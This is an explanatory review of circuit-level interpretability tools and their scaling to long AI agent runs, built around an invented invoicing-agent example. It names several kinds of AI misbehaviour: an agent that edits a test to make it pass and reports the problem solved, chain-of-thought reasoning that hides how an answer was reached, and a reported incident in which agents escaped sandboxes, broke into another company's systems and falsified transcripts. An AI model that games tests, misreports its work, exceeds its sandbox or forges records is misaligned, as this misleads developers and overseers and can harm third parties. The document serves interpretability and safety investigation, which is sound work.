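# Circuit-level interpretability for long AI agent runs

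## What an agent run contains and what circuit tools were built to read

Circuit-level interpretability explains a neural network's output by tracing the internal steps that produced it. For a large language model, which predicts how a text continues, it describes which concepts the model represented while reading a prompt and how those representations led to the next word. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such studies of ten behaviours in one of its commercial models, using short and simple prompts.

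Many language models now work as AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software tools, which it uses over many steps to complete a task, sometimes for hours without human intervention. An agent run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of the model's reasoning, its requests to the tools and their replies. When an agent does something its operators did not want, someone has to explain why, and the cause may be anywhere in a record that can be as long as many books.

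### One small run

Suppose a developer tells an agent that a test in an invoicing program is failing and asks it to fix the problem. The model first writes that the failure probably has to do with tax and that running the test will show the error. Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought. The model then makes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, in this case run the test. The software returns text showing that the expected total was 107 and the program produced 100. After a little more reasoning, the model requests the file that calculates tax and receives its contents.

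The agent can now make the test pass by repairing the tax calculation or by changing the number in the test from 107 to 100. It changes the test, the software confirms the edit, and the agent tells the developer that the problem is solved.

A turn is one uninterrupted block of text from one side, so this run has eight turns, beginning with the developer's request. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on analysing long runs, instead counts one turn per agent output, which would make four.

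The model receives all of this as a single growing text, its context, which has a maximum length that long runs exceed. The usual remedy is context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with something shorter. Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction* describes a version that automatically summarises older material as the limit approaches. *CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) proposes a stricter variant that only cuts or drops text and never rewrites it. With either method, the context at step 500 may no longer contain step 5 in its original form. If the developer had said at the start that nobody should touch the tests, and a summary left that sentence out, the later edit would have an ordinary cause that anyone could find by comparing the summary with the original text.

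### What the model computes at each token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. To write, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Tool calls are also made of tokens, so the agent's choice to edit the test appears at the point in the run where the model wrote the name of the test file and could have written the name of the tax file.

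The computation behind each token passes through a stack of layers. At every token position the model starts with a list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer adds something to that list. The running sum is the residual stream. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, divide the work between two kinds of component. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, so that at the point where the model must name a file it can draw on the test result, or on an instruction many pages back. MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information within one position, using large collections of simple units called neurons. In outline, for one position and one layer:

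new residual stream = old residual stream + what attention brings from this and earlier positions + what the MLP computes

At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. After the last layer, it converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is doing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that raw lists of numbers are opaque to a human reader.

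### Features and the dictionaries that find them

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so individual neurons are mostly poor units for interpreting a model. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

Researchers look instead for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers, that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a kind of dictionary that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries:

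x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises the dictionary for reproducing x inaccurately and for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. The number of nonzero strengths is called L0. In the invented run, the activation at the token "107" might break down into one feature for amounts of money, one for the expected result of a software test and one for mismatches. A transcoder is a related dictionary that imitates what the MLP layers compute, which lets researchers follow the computation from one feature to the next. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using such dictionaries, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues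 found on the order of a hundred features active at each token position (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

Researchers label features afterwards, by looking at passages of text in which a feature is active and describing what they have in common. The labels are rough, and a feature is often narrower than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Anyone who reads "the test-result feature was active" in an analysis of an agent should therefore remember that several features may share that description and each may cover only some of the cases.

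### A circuit that researchers traced

A circuit is a set of features and the influences among them that produce a behaviour. In the standard small example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

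They answered the question with an attribution graph, which maps which features influenced which others, and by how much, for one output on one prompt. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

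A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, since it describes a more readable but imperfect stand-in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an internal step representing the state helped determine the answer.

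For the agent with the failing test, an investigator would build an attribution graph for the token at which it named the test file. The graph might show that features for making the test pass contributed more to that token than features for an error in the tax calculation. This account would be partial. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The account would also apply only to that occasion. In a joint overview introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but do not directly show how it adds numbers in general. This second limit matters less to an investigator than to a scientist, since the investigator's question is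 usually about one action on one occasion.

### From tens of words to millions of tokens

When Anthropic published this work on March 27, 2025, it wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even on prompts of only tens of words. Models at the time already supported their answers with reasoning thousands of words long. To analyze reasoning of that length, Anthropic wrote, researchers would have to improve both the method and the way they make sense of its results, "perhaps with AI assistance".

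Agents have since greatly increased the length of text that circuit tools would need to read. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) presents 138 realistic tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, which take an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. Pilditch and colleagues analyse a larger evaluation, in which another research group asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent produced 580 outputs and 554 tool calls, went through 8 context compactions and started 79 sub-agents to do parts of the job. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues add that evaluations can run to billions of tokens.

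At a hundred active features per token, applying the 2025 method to a run of 13 million tokens would involve more than a billion feature activations, not counting the influences among them. Analyst time is an even tighter limit. At three hours per graph, tracing just one token in each of the main agent's 580 outputs would take 1,740 hours, close to a full working year, and would leave out every sub-agent. The three-hour figure is also for short prompts, and graphs become harder to build and read as the text before the chosen token grows.

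Most of a long run is routine, though, so analysing one is less daunting than the totals suggest. In the research project, writing the paper and reviewing drafts took up roughly three quarters of the tokens that Pilditch and colleagues assigned to activities. Coming up with possible solutions took about 22,000 tokens out of 14.5 million. An AI model gave each output one main activity label, so it may have missed ideas that came up during other work. Even so, someone who wants to know why the agent chose its method can begin with a very small part of the record.

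### The question an investigator asks

An investigator usually wants to know what the agent was trying to do in a run and why it took a particular action. Similarly, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's own inquiries into unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on what in its context drove the decision. In the invented run, the agent may have concluded that 107 was out of date, it may have been looking for the easiest way to make the test pass, or something in the tax file, such as a comment warning against changes, may have steered it away from the proper repair.

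The chain of thought is the first place to look for an explanation, and it is often sufficient, but it can also mislead. When Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found one internal path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the one. In a more worrying case, the researchers gave Claude a hard problem with a hint about the answer. Claude worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer, but its written reasoning looked like a calculation. Chains of thought may also be starting to leave out more of the reasoning, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

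*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding the parts of a run that caused a given behaviour. It reports that the causal evidence often appears long before the behaviour. Many unsafe actions in the benchmark had no single trigger that could explain them.

A real investigation from 2026 shows how little of this investigators can yet do using a model's internals. In July, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published reports. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could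 not rule out better forgeries. It had no access to the main model involved, and its 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability. Henry infers that nobody read the model's internals because the reports don't mention anyone doing so, which is fairly strong evidence in documents of that length.

The lack of suitable tools is part of the reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage that Henry quotes, that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. The team also announced there that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of decomposing models completely to research that can help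 with safety within 6 to 18 months.

Because complete tracing is not feasible, the practical approach is to start with the whole run and narrow down. The investigator first summarises the model's internal state across the run, for instance by recording which features were active in each turn. They then select the decision points, the steps where what the model does strongly affects the rest of the run. In the small example, the decision point is likely to be the turn after the tax file arrived. The investigator reads the activations at those few steps with tools that put them into words, and traces a circuit only where a specific question about cause remains. AI assistants can do some of this work. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that they might help people make sense of traced circuits, and Pilditch and colleagues used a model to label what the main agent was doing at each of its outputs.

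Any of these methods can produce a convincing but false explanation, so the results still need checking. For example, if the expected value of 107 led the agent to edit the test, then weakening the features for that value, or rerunning the agent from the same turn with a different number in the test, should change what the agent does.

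## Building an attribution graph, and how its cost grows with length

Tracing one token takes several steps, most of which need more computing resources as the text before the token grows. The main open-source tools follow the standard procedure from Ameisen and colleagues.

### Training the dictionary

The procedure starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a variant in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the encoder computes the feature strengths a(ℓ):

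a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

The matrix W_enc(ℓ) has one row per feature, and the multiplication measures how closely the residual stream matches each feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

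Training adjusts the matrices to bring ŷ(ℓ) close to the true MLP output y(ℓ), with a penalty for activating many features. The 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token, summed over all layers.

Attribution graphs are shorter when each transcoder feature can write to many layers. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But it also left out an interaction visible in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how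 the model works.

### Replacing the MLPs

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model that computes with features instead of neurons. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest dictionary had the same top prediction as the original on about half of a set of non-trivial test prompts. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, making it too inaccurate to use directly in place of the original.

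To study one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, corrected for that prompt alone. They run the original model once and record three things:

- the attention patterns, which are the weights with which each attention head (one of several units working in parallel in an attention layer) draws on each earlier position;
- the normalisation denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size under control;
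- the errors y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), which are whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position.

The local model holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their recorded values and adds the errors back as constants, so its output exactly matches the original model's. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

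Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If a feature were twice as strong, its direct contribution to the input of any later feature would double, so a single number can describe each link.

### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the candidate next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

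A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of the source, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. To compute w, the method follows the vectors that s writes to the residual stream, through the frozen attention heads and along the stream itself, and measures how well they match the direction that t reads. The input to t, before JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges.

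In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a Texas feature (strength 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (strength 3, weight 0.4) and 0.8 from errors. Its total input is 4.0, and the fifth that comes from errors is unexplained.

A single backward pass starts at a chosen node, runs through the network in reverse, and computes all the edges into that node. A full graph needs a pass for every active feature as well as for the output.

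### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500.

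A person then groups features that play the same role on this prompt. In a graph explaining how a model completed the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled every case they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), one of several attempts to label graphs automatically, proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

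The last step is to test the graph by intervening in the original model, as in the Dallas example. With attention held fixed, changing a feature will almost always change the features it feeds directly, because the edge was calculated from those same quantities. The test is more informative when it checks whether the effect carries on to later features and to the output. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. A stricter test disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. Their responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which groups of features mattered than for estimating the size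 of an effect many layers later.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on features rather than unexplained errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It is more lenient because a path with an error early on still counts partially for its later steps.

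Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a prompt in the style of a patent notice. The graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the graph built with per-layer transcoders of the same size scored 0.37 and 0.78. Even in the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the output started from errors. Pruning lowers the scores further. On an acronym prompt, the default pruning reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

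Smaller models give higher figures. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using their open-source training library, *CLT-Forge*. Imitating the model's output better does not always raise the replacement score. In the joint overview of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues describe fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions more closely. The mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

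An average can also hide a complete failure on a particular input. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not find where the refusal began. Agents read a lot of text that doesn't look like ordinary prose, such as encoded strings, logs and machine-generated code. When a decision depends on such text, it makes sense to check the error nodes at those tokens before trusting the rest of the graph.

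### How the graph grows with the text

The number of active features is

N = tokens × layers × active features per layer

Any feature can in principle influence any other in a later layer and at the same or a later position. About a quarter of all ordered pairs meet both conditions, so the number of possible edges grows with the square of N, and a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. The table shows these counts for an illustrative model with 30 layers and 50 active features per layer. Its last column gives the memory needed to store the full matrix of pairs at two bytes per entry.

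| Tokens | Active features | Pairs of features | Memory for a full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 million | 2.25 trillion | 4.5 terabytes |
| 100,000 | 150 million | 22,500 trillion | 45,000 terabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.25 million trillion | 4.5 million terabytes |

A cross-layer dictionary makes the graph smaller but doesn't change how it grows with length. With Haiku's 235 features per token instead of the table's 1,500, the graph would have about a sixth as many nodes and a fortieth as many pairs, but a million tokens would still produce 235 million nodes.

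Computing time also grows at least as fast as the square of the length of the text, because the number of backward passes rises in proportion to the length and each pass has more text to cover. In the 1,000-token example, a full graph needs 1.5 million passes, or nearly 6,000 batches of 256.

Practical tools avoid this by not building the full graph. They start at the output, find the features with the most influence, trace those, and repeat until they reach a fixed number of features. They treat whatever they leave unexplored as error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stops at the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. That limit reduces the work to about 30 batches, but it covers only one active feature in 200 in the 1,000-token example and one in 200,000 at a million tokens.

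A sample of 7,500 features may capture most of what matters if a handful of positions decide the agent's next action, but not if the decision draws a little from thousands of positions. Lindsey and colleagues list this among the field's open questions. The cap also doesn't remove any error nodes. There is one per layer and position, so a million tokens would produce 30 million of them in a 30-layer model.

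Recording features without the links between them takes much less computation and storage. A sparse autoencoder does the same amount of computation for each token, so the total grows only in proportion to the length. Storing the 1.5 billion feature strengths of the million-token example at eight bytes each would take 12 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The computation is also manageable. For a dictionary with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, reading activations of 2,048 numbers, the encoders need about 4 billion operations per token, compared with roughly 2 billion for a one-billion-parameter model itself. But nobody can read 1.5 billion entries, so some methods average the features over each turn.

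### What the tools cost today

Training the dictionary takes more compute than any other step, but it is done only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, for a two-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for a nine-billion-parameter model with a larger dictionary and more training text. Draye and colleagues measured 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours, for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. If a developer updates the model behind an agent, the old dictionary may fit it less well and may need some retraining.

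Training also requires activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Lindsey and colleagues put the storage for a billion tokens at over 130 terabytes, even for a one-billion-parameter model. Draye and colleagues reduced a 300-million-token collection from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them, which introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues' figure works out to about 130 kilobytes per token, so storing the same data uncompressed for a million-token agent run would take about 130 gigabytes, and more for a larger model.

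Once a dictionary exists, building a graph for a short prompt is quick. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) handles models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, partly by loading the large decoder matrices from disk only when needed. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a separately maintained copy of the library, lists per-layer transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters and gives a default limit of 7,500 features. Neuronpedia hosts the tool on its website, where users can enter a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

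These demonstrations use prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The longest usable prompt depends on the model, the dictionary and the available memory. Hanna and colleagues warn that the number of active features rises with input length, which slows the tracing and makes the table of edges "prohibitively large" unless the user caps it. Lindsey and colleagues treat graphs for contexts of thousands of tokens or more as an unsolved problem.

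Faster processors do little to reduce the hours people spend reading a graph, because even a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head selects earlier positions by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each candidate, then copies information from the positions it selects. The standard graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it covers the copying but omits the selection.

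Sometimes the explanation for an answer lies entirely in how the model selected it from the prompt. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

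The gap matters more when the cause is further back in the run. Information can pass from one position to another only through attention, and a head at step 500 of an agent run can attend to a vast number of earlier positions. Suppose the developer in the invoicing example had forbidden changes to the tests, and the instruction was still in the context when the agent edited one. A standard graph of the edit might contain no path from the instruction. The investigator would learn that the instruction had little direct influence, but not whether the relevant heads had attended to a later message instead. An intervention that also held attention fixed could not show this either.

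Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover selection. A head's score for a pair of positions comes from multiplying the activation at one by the activation at the other, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

score = sum over all i and j of aᵢ · bⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

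Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W_QK is the head's matrix for comparing them. The largest terms indicate which combination of concepts made the head attend to the key position.

An investigator also has to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and each layer multiplies the number of possible routes through the heads. If each layer has 16 heads and a route can also skip the layer, ten layers allow about two trillion routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and can be divided among that layer's heads. The drawback is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the resulting attributions may hold only for the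 exact prompt analyzed.

The method supplied the missing step in the multiple-choice example. The attention heads that copied the letter matched a query feature, active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, with a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one shifted the model's answer. The method only partly explained how the model identified 1945 as correct, because errors prevented a full trace.

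Two weaknesses of the method matter for long runs. First, positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why the head attended to other positions instead of an instruction means examining those positions' scores, and the method cannot automatically identify the important ones. Second, the number of feature pairs is large. With 50 features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, so comparing a single late token with a million earlier ones gives 2.5 billion.

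Testing a particular suspicion takes much less computation. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that calculates these contributions in real time for any two tokens the user picks. An investigator could, for instance, check the link between the forbidden edit and the instruction against it.

Their case studies also show that looking only at the token a head attends to can be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated letter "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features at that position, and the later head was responding to them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. In an agent run, the position a head reads may also hold information from elsewhere, and the investigator then has to trace that earlier transfer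 too.

Other researchers try to simplify attention first. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In one comparison, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the further-trained model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This training changes the model, so it has to be done before the run that someone wants to explain.

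### Tracing neurons instead of dictionary features

Training a dictionary is unnecessary if the model's own neurons are good enough units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that they often are, and that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers had measured the output of the MLP, which mixes the contributions of many neurons, instead of each neuron's activation. They had also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's importance. Switching to activations alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

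The improved importance estimate, called RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the given input, and it too freezes attention. It then scores every neuron at every position in one backward pass, instead of the ten used by the older method. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour when the researchers set the other neurons to their average values.

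Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found in Claude. Adjusting each group changed the model's top answer in the expected way, with one exception. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Finding the same structure in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that the original circuit was an artifact of the dictionary.

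Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they had kept only the most active neurons in their test. Arora and colleagues point out that this test left out the obvious comparison, running the same tracing method on neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since examined 13 open transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). In later layers, over half of all feature activations generally came from features that closely copied a single neuron. Only these features reappeared reliably when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start. An investigator whose explanation rests on any other feature should therefore want an intervention to support it, since a retrained transcoder might not contain that feature.

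Dictionaries still have advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the text that most strongly activated the feature chosen for each. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than those from another common type. But after a small trained correction, the most active neurons predicted the model's output better than transcoders did.

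For a long agent run, the main practical advantage of neurons is that an investigator can start on a model for which nobody has trained a dictionary. A single backward pass can rank every neuron in the context, although that pass must still fit in memory. Computing the edges between neurons still takes a lot of compute, so Arora and colleagues first kept only the top 1,000 neurons, which allowed up to 500,000 edges per example. Even for a single short question, the Dallas circuit contained 257 neurons, more than a person could easily interpret.

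## Assumptions that fail when a model acts over many steps

Better hardware and software could make tracing much more efficient, but in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) argue that this would not be enough to explain agents. Mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that includes circuit tracing, has had most of its successes on short, fixed prompts. Aghzal and colleagues think its methods depend on assumptions that often fail once a model acts, sees the result and acts again.

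### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

A surface-level failure is a mistake in writing out an action. In one example, an agent looking for attractions in Hong Kong picks the right link but leaves out a closing bracket. The error is visible in the output, and researchers have already found the mechanisms behind many errors of this kind.

In a trajectory-level failure, the agent decides to do the wrong thing, even though everything it writes may be well formed. For example, an agent asked to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com ran a Google search, clicked on a result and ended up on Wikipedia. Such a failure can follow from one bad decision or build up as the agent gradually drifts from its goal. In the invoicing example, misspelling the tax file's name would be a surface-level failure, while changing the test to make it pass would be a trajectory-level one.

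Aghzal and colleagues expect current methods to work partially on agents' surface-level failures but to be inadequate for trajectory-level ones. They accept that some failures will fall between these two types.

### The three assumptions

Localizability is the assumption that a few positions in the text and a few components of the model account for a behaviour. It holds for a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where researchers can change "keys" to "key", watch the verb change, and trace the effect from that word. But an agent's next action may depend on the task, the current page and everything it has done so far, often with no obvious place to start tracing.

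Circuit analysis assumes stationarity, meaning that a comparable baseline exists. Activation patching, a standard way to test causes, needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other and check whether the output changes. In an agent run, every action lengthens the context and may change the environment, so no two steps match. Causes also often lie far back in the run, so an investigator could trace the wrong step.

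The closed-system assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model. It fails when the outcome also depends on the environment. For example, a web agent may take the same actions before and after a site update but succeed in only one case.

The closed-system assumption causes the least trouble when the goal is to explain a single action. The environment can influence the model only through the text it receives, so the recorded context contains whatever the website contributed to the choice. A site update may explain why an action failed without affecting why the agent chose it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal and colleagues) no longer lists this assumption in its November 2026 rewrite. The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem for activation patching than for attribution graphs, which need only one run.

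### A web agent that named missing page elements

Both versions of the paper include a case study of a web agent using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The agent worked on live websites for at most ten steps per task. At each step, its prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified description of the page, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters to choose only from that list.

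The agent hallucinated buttons or search boxes in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions across 300 runs. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The list had no such box, but the agent could have clicked "Shop".

To see how the model arrived at such names, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers directly into words. In hallucinated cases, the later layers settled on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". One layer often favoured the Chinese word for "search" before the English word replaced it. The model seems to have followed a general pattern of what a website should offer without checking the page. Aghzal and colleagues therefore treat these hallucinations as trajectory-level failures.

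The researchers amplified the output of each MLP layer tenfold, one layer at a time, and added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes did little. Some turned valid actions into invalid ones, but these were strings such as "VA R-1000000000..." rather than plausible names for missing buttons. The researchers then tried dozens of combinations. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP layers. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Since valid actions were twice as common as hallucinations, those rates would lower the overall share of hallucinations only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

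This is good evidence against a simple fault in a few components. It is weaker evidence against circuit tracing, because the researchers scaled whole heads and layers, which is much cruder than changing individual features, and did not build attribution graphs.

In cases where the model invented a name beginning with "Search", the researchers added noise to one section of the prompt and measured the probability of that word. Noise in the action list reduced it to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. The list influenced the choice, but the test could not show which property of the list led the model to invent a search box.

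The source of the agent's information also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover its name from the history when noise obscured the list. An investigator who disturbed only the list at those steps would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the list never mattered.

**Baselines.** To create matched pairs, Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list of actions and ran the step again. Only 38% of these edits produced a hallucination. In the other cases, the agent chose another valid action. One step later, the original and edited runs chose the same action in 28% of pairs, and the pages they reached shared about half of their words.

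Runs that diverge this fast are unsuitable for step-by-step comparison, but at the edited step the two prompts still differ in just one list entry. Researchers could study only the 38% of pairs that produced the failure. For later steps, they could use resampling, which compares many reruns instead of one matched pair.

**Early warning signs.** A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, could predict a hallucination from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it would score a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model had already committed to the bad action, but the probe may instead have detected a kind of page where hallucinations are common, such as one without a search box.

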